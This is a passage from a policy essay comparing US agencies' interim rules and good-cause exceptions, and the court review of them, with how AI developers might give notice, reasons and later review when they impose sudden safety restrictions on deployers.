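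Agencies that follow up on rules they issued before taking comments tend to change them. GAO examined 77 major rules from 2003 to 2010 for which agencies had requested comments after issuing them and had some freedom to change them. Agencies followed up on 51 and altered the text of 31, mostly because of the comments. The Department of Homeland Security, for instance, dropped two requirements from an air cargo screening rule, which made it cheaper to follow. The change took almost two years, and cargo companies bore the extra cost in the meantime.

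Six in ten of the abandoned rules may not have contained similar mistakes, because agencies may be more likely to revisit a rule they already know is faulty. But the 26 rules with no follow-up weren't trivial. One defined a pre-existing medical condition for the 2010 health care law and drew 4,627 comments. Officials later said the comments had informed their guidance, but there was no published reply that commenters could use to check this.

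GAO asked the White House budget office to encourage agencies to answer such comments. The office declined, saying agencies should decide case by case.

### Six months for a workplace danger

Congress has sometimes written a time limit into the law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 allows the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to issue an emergency temporary standard if workers face "grave danger" from a toxic substance or a new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard binds employers as soon as OSHA publishes it and serves as the proposal for a permanent standard, which OSHA must issue within six months.

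OSHA has rarely used its power to issue emergency standards and has usually lost when challenged. It had issued nine before the pandemic, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022). Courts heard challenges to six of them and upheld only one of those six in full.

OSHA's 1983 emergency standard for asbestos shows how the time limit affected the courts' reasoning. The standard cut the permitted level in workplace air to a quarter of the old limit, and OSHA estimated that six months at the lower level would save 80 lives. In *Asbestos Information Association v. OSHA* (1984), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered only the harm the standard could prevent during its six months, found the estimate too uncertain, and blocked the standard. A developer should make a similar comparison, counting only the harm that acting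 early would prevent. But 80 deaths is a lot to discount for uncertainty. OSHA completed a permanent standard in 1986, with a limit even lower than the emergency one.

Six months is also far too short for OSHA to write a permanent standard. Congress's auditors reported in 2012 that its standards had taken more than seven years on average. In June 2021, OSHA issued an emergency standard to protect health care workers from COVID-19. It withdrew almost all of it that December because it couldn't finish the permanent version in close to the time the law allowed, even though a new variant was spreading and the virus was no less dangerous to nurses. OSHA abandoned the permanent standard in January 2025.

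In November 2021, OSHA also told employers with at least 100 workers to require either vaccination or regular testing. The rule covered about 84 million people. The Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022 by six votes to three. The majority thought that Congress had empowered OSHA to deal with dangers at work, and that COVID-19 was a danger people faced everywhere. The rule's six-month limit didn't change the outcome, because the court objected to the rule's scope rather than its duration.

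### Two years for a new drug

The Controlled Substances Act has a more practical time limit. Until 1984, the government needed six to twelve months to ban a new drug, and underground chemists used that time to sell slightly altered versions of banned ones. Congress then allowed the attorney general to ban a substance temporarily to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", a power the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) exercises.

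The DEA must publish notice of its intent at least 30 days before the ban begins. It has to consider only three factors, which concern how people abuse the drug and the risk to public health, instead of the eight required for a permanent ban. Temporary bans originally lasted one year and could be extended by six months. Since 2012, they have lasted two years and can be extended by one year while the permanent decision is under way.

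In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple convicted of making a drug known as Euphoria argued that Congress had given away too much of its power to define crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, citing the conditions Congress had placed on the use of that power. Nobody can challenge a temporary ban directly in court, but the justices held that someone prosecuted under one can argue in their defence that it was unlawful.

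The 30-day notice is surprising for an emergency power, because it gives dealers a month to sell their stock. But it has also stopped at least one ban that many people considered a mistake. In August 2016, the DEA announced that it would temporarily ban the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people use to manage pain or to stop taking opioids. Users protested, members of Congress objected, and six weeks after the announcement the DEA withdrew the notice and asked for public comments, which the law didn't require it to do.

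The time limit has been less effective at forcing a decision. In February 2018, the DEA temporarily banned all substances related to fentanyl, including ones that nobody had yet made. Some scientists worried that such a broad ban would delay research into overdose treatments. The ban was due to end in February 2020, but Congress repeatedly extended it, sometimes by only a few weeks, and made it permanent in July 2025. Each extension at least required a public vote, but lawmakers weren't in a good position to consider whether the ban was too broad when new forms of fentanyl would become legal within days if it expired.

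### Expiry dates or promises to revisit

An agency that has promised to revisit a rule will often do nothing if it is busy or finds the comments awkward. The rule then stays in force unless it has an expiry date, so including one matters a great deal.

The American Action Forum suggests that Congress should make all interim rules expire after a fixed period, such as three years, unless the agency finalises them. The White House budget office opposed fixed dates in a comment by one of its officials, *Comment from Government Member Alex Goodenough on Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking* (Goodenough, 2024). He preferred that agencies announce a target date. He argued that emergencies come in clusters and may last for years, so many rules could expire just when an agency is busiest. He called one year "far too short" and suggested that if there had to be a period, it should be at least three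 years and only non-binding advice. Temporary tax regulations already expire by law after three years.

His warning about short deadlines is sound, as OSHA's experience shows. Target dates are less convincing. Agencies already say they will answer significant comments in a later final rule, but they issued no final rule for more than half of the major interim rules, and a date they can miss without consequence adds little to that promise.

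An agency can also set its own expiry date. In October 2019, the Department of Agriculture issued an interim rule for growing hemp, which Congress had recently legalised, and set it to end on November 1, 2021. The department published the final rule in January 2021, more than nine months early, and relaxed several requirements that growers had complained about, such as by giving them 30 days instead of 15 to harvest after testing a crop. The department might have done the same without a deadline, and one success proves little. But it had chosen a period long enough to finish the work, and nobody did that for OSHA.

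No one appears to have compared similar rules with and without expiry dates, so the case for expiry dates rests on examples like these. They support only the conclusion that an expiry date is better than a promise at preventing forgotten rules, provided that the agency can realistically make a permanent decision in time. An expiry date does not guarantee that anyone will consider a rule carefully before renewing it.

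The case for expiry dates is also stronger for restrictions than for relief. About 70% of the major rules that GAO examined in 2012 involved federal payments, such as disaster aid. People who need the money suffer if one of those rules expires by accident, whereas the accidental expiry of a restriction gives people back a freedom, which is harmful only if the danger is still there. For the hospital firm, an expiry date on the potassium block would require somebody at the developer to write down why the block should continue. If the developer only promised to revisit the block, the firm would have to find somebody willing to reopen the question.

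### Two interim rules about AI

The US government has also used interim rules for AI. On January 15, 2025, five days before a change of president, the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion rule. It divided countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It also required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models.

The department didn't need to claim good cause, because the law on export controls exempts such rules from notice and comment. It asked for comments anyway, until May 15, the day companies had to start complying with most of the rule. People could therefore comment before the main restrictions applied to them, as with an ordinary proposal, but the department hadn't promised to do anything in response before then.

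On May 13, two days before the deadline, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Companies and governments had already spent four months preparing. The interim rule ended because of a change of government, not a review of the comments. GAO's list of major interim rules, which runs up to January 20, 2025, doesn't include this one even though a whole industry was watching it, perhaps because the government's database didn't classify it as major.

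A second interim rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, covers remote access to AI chips. Overseas data centres had let Chinese AI developers use Nvidia chips without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

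## How courts tell a real emergency from an excuse

Courts that review good cause claims compare what the agency wrote with what it did and with the evidence it had, because a judge can seldom find out whether an official who declared an emergency believed in it. This comparison can expose pretext, where the stated reason hides the real one, or honest exaggeration. The court usually doesn't need to decide which it has found.

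Courts have no single test for deciding whether an emergency is real. *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures* (Raso, 2015) lists eleven considerations that have mattered in past cases and concludes that predicting the outcome of a new case is generally hazardous. But judges repeatedly rely on a few signs.

### What judges look for

One sign of an excuse is that the agency waited before acting. In October 2020, two departments tightened the rules for hiring skilled foreign workers without first taking comments. They cited pandemic unemployment, which had jumped about six months earlier. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Department of Homeland Security* (2020), a federal court in California rejected that justification. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court listed earlier cases in which delays of six to eight months had contradicted an agency's finding of good cause. An agency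 that waits that long either didn't think the danger was urgent or could have used the time to take comments.

An agency can also run out of time through its own fault. The Commerce Department had to update its limits on Pacific groundfish catches every year, and the update predictably ran late. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Evans* (2003), the Ninth Circuit refused to accept this as good cause.

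Courts are more forgiving when someone other than the agency sets the deadline. In *United States v. Reynolds* (2013), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, recalled that it had once excused an agency that Congress had given 49 days to write comprehensive rules, but had not excused another that had at least three months. In *Petry v. Block* (1984), the D.C. Circuit accepted the combination of a tight deadline and a staff of three, though it said neither would have been enough alone.

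Even when an emergency is real, judges also want evidence that the particular rule can't wait. The government issued its November 2020 rule on Medicare drug prices during the pandemic, but high drug prices were a much older problem, and a federal court in Maryland found no good cause in *Association of Community Cancer Centers v. Azar* (2020). By contrast, the D.C. Circuit accepted that hurricane damage to telephone networks was an ongoing emergency that justified immediate rules on repairing them.

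A narrow rule is easier to defend than a sweeping one, because it does less damage if the agency is wrong. A rule that reaches far beyond the emergency also suggests that the agency wanted it anyway. But in *Mid-Tex Electric Cooperative v. FERC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit said that a rule's limited nature could not by itself justify skipping public comment. The court still upheld the energy regulator's interim rule, because the rule was short-lived, the agency had already compiled a record on the subject, and companies were relying on it.

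Courts have disagreed most about whether taking comments after issuing a rule suggests a real emergency. In *New Jersey v. EPA* (1980), the D.C. Circuit refused to accept that later comments could make up for not taking them beforehand, citing the "psychological and bureaucratic realities" of commenting on a finished rule. In *Federal Express v. Mineta* (2004), the same court gave the agency credit for eventually considering comments.

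### One rule in nine appeals courts

In July 2006, Congress passed a law requiring people convicted of sex offences to register where they live, work and study, and to update their registration within three business days of moving. The law let the attorney general specify how it applied to people convicted before it passed. On February 28, 2007, he issued an interim rule that covered all of them immediately, and invited comments for the next two months. Prosecutors then charged people who had moved without registering, and some defendants argued that the rule was invalid because he had not invited public comment before issuing it.

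Nine federal appeals courts ruled on that argument. All nine reviewed the same rule and the same published reasons, so their answers differ mostly because of the judges. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Ross* (2017) was the last of the nine and lists the other eight.

| Appeals court | First ruled | Good cause? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh Circuit | 2008 | Apparently yes | Upheld the rule |
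| Fourth Circuit | 2009 | Yes | Upheld the rule |
| Sixth Circuit | 2009 | No | Refused to apply the rule |
| Eleventh Circuit | 2010 | Yes | Upheld the rule |
| Ninth Circuit | 2010 | No | Refused to apply the rule |
| Fifth Circuit | 2011 | No | Excused the error as harmless |
| Third Circuit | 2013 | No | Refused to apply the rule |
| Eighth Circuit | 2014 | No | Refused to apply the rule |
| D.C. Circuit | 2017 | No | Refused to apply the rule |

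Six of the nine courts found no good cause, but only five ruled for the defendants. The Seventh Circuit's ruling carries little weight because it dismissed the argument as "frivolous" without explaining why. The rulings also aren't independent, since later courts could read the earlier opinions. The government won two of the first three rulings, while the last five courts all found no good cause. Justia's summary of *United States v. Brewer* (2014) describes the Eighth Circuit as joining four other courts.

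The attorney general had given two reasons. He wanted to remove any uncertainty about whom the law covered and to protect the public from offenders who might otherwise avoid registering while he took comments.

Billy Joe Reynolds moved from Missouri to Pennsylvania in September 2007 without registering and received an 18-month sentence. The Third Circuit vacated his conviction. The judges noted that every new law leaves some uncertainty until an agency writes the rules, so accepting uncertainty as a reason to skip comments would excuse agencies from ever taking them. That reason also made little sense here, because asking for comments on a rule already in force tells people that it might change. The safety reason merely repeated the purpose of the law. The judges wanted a specific event or fact showing why the harm would get worse during a comment period.

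In *United States v. Dean* (2010), the Eleventh Circuit held that the government needed only good reason to believe that delay would do real harm, even if there was no emergency. The judges thought the attorney general's rule would prevent sexual assaults by letting federal authorities find and prosecute unregistered sex offenders at once. The attorney general had taken seven months to issue the rule, but the judges considered only whether further delay would cause harm.

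On that last point, the Eleventh Circuit's logic matches the developer's comparison. The harm that a classifier could prevent over the next thirty days is the same whether the developer discovered the danger yesterday or last winter. A harm can also be worth stopping early even if it isn't getting worse. But when an official waits months to act, the delay is evidence of how serious he thought the harm was. If courts ignored that delay, an agency could create an emergency by waiting.

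The D.C. Circuit counted a delay of 217 days and noted that Congress had given states three years to make their own registration systems comply. Neither Congress nor the attorney general had acted as though a 30-day comment period would be dangerous.

### How closely to look

The courts also disagreed about how much weight to give the attorney general's judgment. A court can decide for itself whether the agency had good cause (*de novo* review), or it can ask only whether the agency's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained (the "arbitrary and capricious" standard). The Third Circuit also identified a mixed approach, in which judges decide for themselves whether a reason counts as good cause but defer to the agency on the facts behind it.

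Suppose an agency skips public comment because it expects a rush of applications. Under the mixed approach, judges decide for themselves whether a rush could justify skipping comment, but they accept the agency's prediction of a rush unless that prediction is unreasonable.

In the registration cases, the choice of standard of review didn't determine the result. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits deferred, but only the Eleventh found good cause. The Fourth and Sixth Circuits both seem to have reviewed the good-cause claim afresh, and they also split. The Third and Ninth Circuits didn't choose a standard, and the Third explained that the claim failed even under the most lenient one.

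Schneider (2021), in *Judicial Review of Good Cause Determinations Under the Administrative Procedure Act*, found that courts disagree about what counts as good cause and how far to defer to agencies. He favours review without deference. The Congressional Research Service doubts that the standard of review has made much difference, because nearly all courts say they read the good cause exception narrowly. It expects courts to settle on a mixed approach. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes independently but still defer to agencies on facts and policy.

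### Two months of preparation

In October 2017, federal departments issued interim rules that let more employers leave contraception out of their health plans for religious or moral reasons. The departments said they needed to act at once, partly to end legal uncertainty. In *California v. Azar* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that a desire to end uncertainty sooner is not by itself good cause for acting at once, and neither is speculation about harm with no support in the agency's record.

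The Supreme Court was more generous in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022). In November 2021, the health secretary had ordered health care facilities that take Medicare or Medicaid money to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. He skipped the public comment period because he expected infections to surge that winter. The department had spent about two months preparing the rule, but the court held by five votes to four that this delay did not undermine its claim of urgency.

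The likely effects of a comment period help explain the different outcomes. In the vaccine case, winter would have arrived, and patients might have caught the virus from unvaccinated staff. In the contraception case, a dispute that had already lasted for years would have lasted a few months longer. The health department had also spent its two months writing a long and complicated vaccine rule. A developer could similarly defend taking two weeks to train a classifier, but not leaving a report of the danger unread for two weeks.

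The decision still gives agencies a lot of room to regulate before taking comments. The department could have published a short proposal in September and taken comments while it worked out the details. Justice Alito, one of the four dissenters, objected that the majority had set no limit on agencies that regulate first and listen later.

### How often agencies win

Nobody seems to have published a success rate for good cause claims alone. The closest figure is from Raso, who searched the legal database Westlaw for court cases from 1995 to 2012 in which someone challenged an agency for avoiding the usual rulemaking procedure. Agencies won 105 of the 156 cases (67%). In the cases they lost, courts vacated (cancelled) at least 45% of the rules.

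The sample includes agencies that relied on other exceptions, such as the one for rules that merely interpret existing law, so the success rate for good cause alone could be higher or lower. The sample also covers only disputes that led to lawsuits, so a two-thirds success rate in court doesn't mean that two-thirds of all agencies' claims are sound.

Two other studies that Raso cites found that agencies lost less often, but they measured something different. Jody Freeman and Joseph Doherty found that agencies lost about 26% of 72 procedural challenges decided between 1994 and 2004. Every rule in that sample had gone through notice and comment, so the disputes were about how well the agency had done it. In a study covering 1984 and 1985, agencies lost eight of 55 procedural challenges.

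The threat of a lawsuit may matter more than the win rate. Agencies skipped notice and comment for about 52% of the rules they completed from 1995 to 2012, but the EPA did so for 45% and the FCC for only 15%. Those two agencies issued 9% of all rules but accounted for 67% of the 282 challenged rules that Freeman and Doherty collected. People rarely sue over a separate duty to analyse a rule's effects on small businesses, and agencies avoided that duty for more than 92% of rules.

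Raso concludes that agencies avoid procedures more often when a successful lawsuit is less likely. He warns that the comparison between agencies is only suggestive, because some, such as the Defense Department, have better legal grounds for skipping comment. But it fits Lin's suspicion that the EPA is careful partly because its critics watch it closely.

### What happens to a rule that fails

Courts usually vacate a rule when the agency skipped public comment without good cause. Chief Justice Roberts has remarked that judges on the D.C. Circuit vacate agency actions routinely. A court can instead leave the rule in force while the agency corrects its mistake. It decides by weighing how serious the mistake is against how much disruption vacating the rule would cause.

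Courts rarely leave a rule in force when the agency took no comments, but the D.C. Circuit did so in *Sugar Cane Growers Cooperative v. Veneman* (2002). The government had paid farmers in surplus sugar to destroy part of their crop, and they had already destroyed it by the time the court ruled.

Courts are more lenient if the agency's only mistake was to skip the 30-day wait. Two have held that such a rule still takes effect, but 30 days late.

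A court can also decide that an error was harmless and do nothing. In civil cases, courts seldom do this if the agency took no comments at all and it is at all uncertain whether comments would have changed the outcome. Judges don't just ask whether the agency would have issued the same rule anyway because, as the Third Circuit explained, an agency could always say yes. The Third Circuit added that in a criminal case like Reynolds's, the government has to prove that the error was harmless.

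In *Riverbend Farms*, the Agriculture Department had no good cause for skipping the official procedure when it set weekly limits on navel oranges. The growers' challenge to the skipped procedure still failed. For decades the department had held public meetings where growers could object before it set each limit, so the Ninth Circuit decided that they had already had a fair hearing.

The choice of remedy can also determine when a defective rule starts to bind people. The attorney general finalised guidelines on sex-offender registration in July 2008, after taking comments. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Valverde* (2010) that registration became compulsory for past offenders 30 days later, on August 1, 2008. The D.C. Circuit thought the guidelines didn't count, because the attorney general had written them mistakenly believing that Congress had left him no choice. It recognised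 only his final rule of December 2010, so it vacated the conviction of Anthony Ross, who had moved to Ohio in 2009. Under the Ninth Circuit's reading, the requirement would already have applied to Ross when he moved.

### Whether later comments should repair the fault

The Supreme Court reviewed the final contraception rules in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020). The departments had issued interim rules, taken comments, and then published final rules. A lower court had struck down the final rules too, partly because it doubted that the departments had read the comments with an open mind. The Supreme Court found no open-mindedness test in the Administrative Procedure Act. It treated the interim rules' request for comments as equivalent to a proposal and considered any remaining fault harmless.

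An agency that follows an interim rule with a final one is fairly safe from procedural challenges to the final rule. Courts may also dismiss challenges to the interim rule, because they often decline to review a rule that has been replaced.

If an agency can repair the fault by taking comments later, it has less reason to ask for them first. The law scholars Kristin Hickman and Mark Thomson foresaw this problem and, as Seidenfeld notes, proposed in 2016 that courts presume that rules issued before comment are invalid unless the agency shows otherwise. People also comment differently on a rule that already binds them. Some companies will have paid to comply and may no longer want the rule changed, and officials will have defended it in public.

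Seidenfeld replies that notice and comment has become so slow that it can itself do harm. He wants courts to accept interim rules more readily when the early benefits probably outweigh any damage to the final version. But an agency would need objective evidence that its interim rule improves on the existing situation, and a difference in values wouldn't be enough. He also thinks judges may need to review the final rule differently, because the interim one will have influenced it.

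The evidence supports both sides. GAO found that agencies that follow up on such rules often change them, so officials don't always ignore late comments. *Little Sisters* also gives agencies a reason to issue a final rule, because it protects them in court. But that reason is weak when nobody is likely to sue, and many interim rules never become final. A bill introduced in the 118th Congress, which began in 2023, would have made an interim rule expire after 180 days unless the agency had started the ordinary procedure.

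*Ross* suggests a fairer compromise, in which an agency could keep a rule it had properly reconsidered but couldn't count on keeping the penalties it had imposed in the meantime. The D.C. Circuit was willing to assume that later comments might make the final rule valid, but it refused to let them justify punishing someone for earlier conduct. The judges thought that if an agency could cure the fault just by sticking to its rule, it would have an incentive to disregard the comments it eventually took. *Little Sisters* was about final rules and doesn't clearly overturn this reasoning.

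### Repeals without comment

In a memorandum on April 9, 2025, President Trump directed agencies to use the good cause exception when repealing regulations they consider unlawful. He argued that enforcing an unlawful regulation is contrary to the public interest, and that public comment is unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal. Within a week, the Energy Department repealed a definition of "showerhead" without taking comments, acting on a separate order from the president. Other agencies have since claimed good cause to postpone deadlines in pollution rules they were reconsidering.

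This approach lacks most of the signs of a real emergency. A regulation may have been in force for decades, so another two months would rarely matter, and the agency decides when to start. The memorandum's better argument is that comments can't make an unlawful rule lawful, but people may disagree about whether the rule is unlawful. In a 1982 case described by the Congressional Research Service, the D.C. Circuit held that comments on that question were worth hearing. The Interior Department's withdrawal was different because judges had already found the rules it withdrew defective.

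### The truck drivers' licences

One recent case concerns drivers who live in the United States but have their permanent home abroad. On September 29, 2025, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration issued *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2025), an interim rule that stopped states from giving most of them commercial licences. A work permit had been enough before, but the rule required one of three kinds of visa. According to Overdrive's *Court pauses DOT rule seeking to push 200,000 non-domiciled CDL drivers out* (2025), the rule threatened the licences of about 200,000 people.

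The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) said that its rule would make roads safer and that advance notice would set off a rush for licences. In *Rivera Lujan v. FMCSA* (2025), two of three D.C. Circuit judges suspended the rule on November 13 because they found that the drivers and other challengers were likely to win.

The agency had undermined its own safety argument. It admitted in the rule that it lacked enough evidence of a link between a driver's home country and crashes. Its data showed that these drivers held about 5% of commercial licences but accounted for about 0.2% of fatal crashes (five out of 2,399). It also expected less experienced drivers to replace them.

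Judge Henderson, who dissented, pointed out that the agency had said "at least" five crashes, so the true number could be higher. The number would have to be about 120 for these drivers' share of fatal crashes to match their share of licences. That comparison doesn't account for how far each group drives, but the agency was required to show a danger and had not done so.

Her argument about the rush was stronger. In 2021, the agency announced that new drivers would need extra training from the following February, and the number of licences issued nearly doubled in the month before the deadline. The majority didn't discuss this evidence, but could have answered that a rush does harm only if the people who rush are dangerous, and the agency couldn't prove that they were.

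The majority also criticised the agency for predicting, without support, that drivers who had relied on the old rule would find similar work at trivial cost. Elsewhere, the agency had called the licence "a high-value economic credential". A developer that wants to act quickly may also be tempted to assume that deployers will easily find another model.

After the suspension, the court paused the case on December 3 while the agency read more than 8,000 comments, according to Transport Topics' *Appeals Court Pauses Challenge to FMCSA CDL Rule*. On February 13, 2026, four and a half months after the interim rule, the agency published FMCSA's *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026), a final rule that kept the interim one with minor changes. If the agency had published the September text as an ordinary proposal, it might have finished at about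 the same time, so skipping comment gained it roughly six weeks of enforcement but led to a lawsuit.

A June 2026 brief for the Congressional Hispanic Caucus (2026) lists a new challenge to the final rule, with the older case on hold until the court decides the new one. The drivers will have a hard time winning on the missing comment period because of *Little Sisters*. They can still argue that the rule is unreasonable, and the agency's admission about its evidence could help them.

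### When the government invokes national security

Judges tend to look less closely when the government invokes national security, as they did in the case of the two Saudi pilots. In 2026, judges had to decide how far to trust the Pentagon's judgment of an AI developer. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

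In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while Anthropic challenged it. The judges were reluctant to manage how the military buys AI during an active conflict.

The court was unwilling to step in here, even temporarily, whereas in the truck drivers' case it looked for evidence of danger and suspended the rule when it found too little. The comparison is limited because neither the designation nor the ruling here involved public comment.

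Courts' deference to the government has limits even when the government cites security. In late March, a federal court in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, after finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company. To reach that finding, the court had to look beyond the stated security reason and examine the government's motive.

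## Whether lessons from government agencies apply to AI companies

The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't bind private companies, so nobody can sue Anthropic or OpenAI for lacking good cause. Anyone who wants an AI developer to behave like a careful agency needs an argument that the two are alike in the ways that matter. It could go like this:

1. Agencies and developers both set general rules that other people have to plan around.
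2. Both can gain by overstating how urgent a danger is.
3. Comments from the people affected catch mistakes that the author of a rule would miss.
4. A developer that skips notice therefore owes deployers what a careful agency owes the public, namely reasons, a narrow rule and later correction.

The argument works better for some restrictions than for others.

### Customers who can leave

A helicopter operator in Hawaii had no alternative to the FAA, but the hospital firm can switch to another developer or run a downloadable model on its own computers. The government can also send people to prison for breaking its rules, while a developer can usually do no more than stop serving a customer. On this view, a developer is more like a supplier of surgical gloves than a regulator, and hospitals will switch suppliers if it keeps changing the product.

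A firm that needs three months to test a new model can't switch developers in time to avoid the disruption from a sudden restriction. Being able to switch protects the firm only against a developer that imposes sudden restrictions repeatedly, and even then only weakly. If switching would cost the firm $200,000 and each sudden restriction costs it $50,000, it should stay unless it expects switching to spare it more than four such restrictions.

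The EU's Data Act regulates how customers switch between cloud services. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes the aim as removing "vendor lock-in", particularly charges for switching and for moving data out. Those rules may cover some access to AI models, but the hospital firm's main expense is testing, which it would have to pay for under any law.

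Only a few developers train the most capable models, and one jailbreak may work on several of those models, so the developers could all tighten the same rules in the same week. This matters more to a security company that needs the best model available than to the hospital firm, since several companies' models can probably summarise routine blood results.

Dependence can justify a right to notice even without coercion. The EU accepted this in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2019), usually called the platform-to-business regulation, which protects companies that sell through online marketplaces and app stores. Sellers can leave an app store, just as deployers can leave an AI company, but lawmakers didn't think that was enough protection. The preamble explains that sellers increasingly depend on these platforms, which often gives the platforms enough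 bargaining power to act unilaterally and unfairly.

A developer's rules also apply less uniformly than an agency's. Klyman points out that a company in a restricted industry may negotiate a custom contract that allows what the public policy forbids, and that regulators and the public may never know about it. A large hospital chain might get such a contract, but a small firm takes the standard terms, which puts it closer to the position of a regulated business.

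Deployers' freedom to leave reduces what a developer owes them. That is a good reason not to require a full comment period before every change, but the developer should still email deployers and explain the change.

### Who gains from a false alarm

Unlike a government agency, an AI developer can lose customers when it overreacts. If it blocks harmless requests, it can immediately lose sales to competitors. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will react too little, because a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may fall behind competitors that care less about safety. If they are right, extra duties could further discourage developers from acting in cases where they already hesitate.

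That objection holds for restrictions that mainly hurt the developer's own sales, but some restrictions hurt its competitors more. In a hypothetical example, the makers of rival coding tools pay a developer $1 million a month to use its model. If the developer cuts them off, it loses that money but gains $3 million a month from users who switch to its own coding tool. A security scare that gave it a reason to do so would therefore earn it an extra $2 million a month. The hidden safeguard of June 2026 raised a similar suspicion because it applied to people developing rival models. A developer might also welcome an excuse to drop customers who pay less than their requests cost to answer.

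It therefore helps to ask who loses business because of a restriction. A developer that shuts off its own best-selling feature probably believes the danger is real. Outsiders should want stronger evidence if the restriction falls mainly on competitors while the developer's own products keep the blocked function. This test is harder to apply to agencies because they seldom lose anything under their own rules.

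The worry about discouraging necessary restrictions is mostly about delay. A developer that needed outside approval before switching on a classifier could lose days, whereas publishing a page of reasons the following week would take only a few hours of staff time, which is trivial compared with the lost sales.

### What deployers know

If a developer published a draft classifier for comment, people could learn from it the jailbreak it is meant to stop. Asking deployers for comment may also seem pointless, because the developer has seen the test results and misuse attempts, while the hospital firm knows nothing about designing viruses.

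The firm knows what its own requests look like, but the developer may not. Some companies that handle health data arrange for the developer not to store it, which leaves the developer with no collection of real potassium readings to test the classifier on. Agencies have similar gaps in their knowledge, which helps explain why they have often changed rules already in force in response to late comments.

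Confidential consultation avoids much of the secrecy problem. The developer could give a few dozen trusted deployers access to the new classifier for a day without explaining what prompted it, and neither side would have to mention viruses. The hospital firm would run it on 3,000 old requests. If the classifier blocked 90 of them, the developer would learn that about 3% of the firm's harmless traffic would be blocked, and the firm could send the developer invented examples similar to the blocked requests. If the classifier blocked none, the true rate would probably be below 0.1%, provided the old requests were typical. (The usual rule is to divide three by the number of tests, which gives an upper limit with 95% confidence.)

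This kind of consultation has its own problems. Anyone with access to a classifier can probe it for gaps, so the developer would have to choose testers it knows well. These would mostly be large customers, who would also get a day's head start on smaller competitors. And testers can't speak for companies with different interests. If the EPA had privately consulted only Navistar about the engine penalty, it would not have heard Mack's and Volvo's objections.

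Even when developers can't wait a day to act, they can still correct mistakes faster than agencies can. A blocked request can appear in a developer's records immediately, and a developer with a good reporting channel could hear about the potassium readings within hours. By contrast, Hawaii's tour operators waited almost 29 years for permission to apply to fly lower. But people report a mistaken block only if they know about it and have some idea why it happened. According to Klyman, only two of ten leading developers in 2023 gave users any justification when enforcing their usage policies.

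### Duties that no court enforces

Agencies explain their decisions partly because a judge may review the explanation. AI developers don't face that review, so if they were required to explain a restriction, they might write only public relations copy. They might also forget to review the restriction later, even if required to, as agencies have often forgotten their promises to finalise interim rules.

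This is the most serious objection to the argument. Deployers can be entitled to reasons even if no court would order a developer to give them, but in practice somebody has to notice when the developer fails to give them. The critics who got Anthropic to make its hidden safeguard visible were well known, and the restriction affected people who write about AI for a large audience. A restriction that affects potassium readings is unlikely to prompt a public campaign.

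A contract would be more reliable for small deployers. If a developer promised to send written reasons within seven days and to review the restriction within sixty days, a deployer could sue over a missed date, and the court wouldn't need to decide how dangerous the jailbreak was.

If a developer is late in explaining a restriction, service credits or a right to leave the contract without penalty would put pressure on the developer while leaving the restriction in place. Courts often vacate agency rules, but that couldn't be the remedy here, because it would be absurd to restore access to a method for designing viruses over a late explanation.

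The agency record is also skewed, since much of it concerns disputed or major rules. A developer's typical change is probably more like the hundreds of minor EPA corrections that Lin counted than like a rule setting a minimum altitude for helicopters. Disputed rules may make agencies look worse than they usually are. But the rules that nobody watches could be worse than the disputed ones, because officials have less to fear from ignoring the procedure.

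It is hard to tell which effect would be larger for developers, because many of their changes leave no public record. The agency record is therefore much better evidence of how claims of urgency go wrong than of how often developers will make bad ones. It also gives no reason to require a written justification each time a developer retrains a classifier. Hundreds of routine notices would make it hard for the hospital firm to find the few it needs to read, so the duties should apply only to restrictions that noticeably affect deployers.

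### What the law already requires

Several laws already regulate how private companies change their rules or respond to dangers, but most of them protect the public more than deployers.

| Law | Whom it mainly protects | Who can enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU platform-to-business regulation | Businesses that reach consumers through a platform | Those businesses, their associations and, in some countries, public authorities | In force, with a repeal under discussion |
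| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | The public, though deployers get some information | The European Commission, to which deployers can complain | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, rules on high-risk systems | People affected by the finished system | Mainly national authorities | Main duties postponed |
| California's SB 53 | The public | The state attorney general | In effect since January 2026 |
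| New York's RAISE Act | The public | The state attorney general | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| US consumer protection law | Consumers and sometimes small businesses | The Federal Trade Commission and the states, plus private parties under some state laws | In force |
| US contract law | Anyone with a contract, including deployers | Either party | In force |

### Fifteen days for platform sellers

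The platform-to-business regulation comes closest to a notice rule that could suit AI developers. A platform must tell businesses about a change to its terms at least 15 days in advance, and earlier if they need more time to adapt. The preamble gives the removal of an entire feature as an example of a change likely to need longer notice. If the platform doesn't give proper notice, the change is void from the start.

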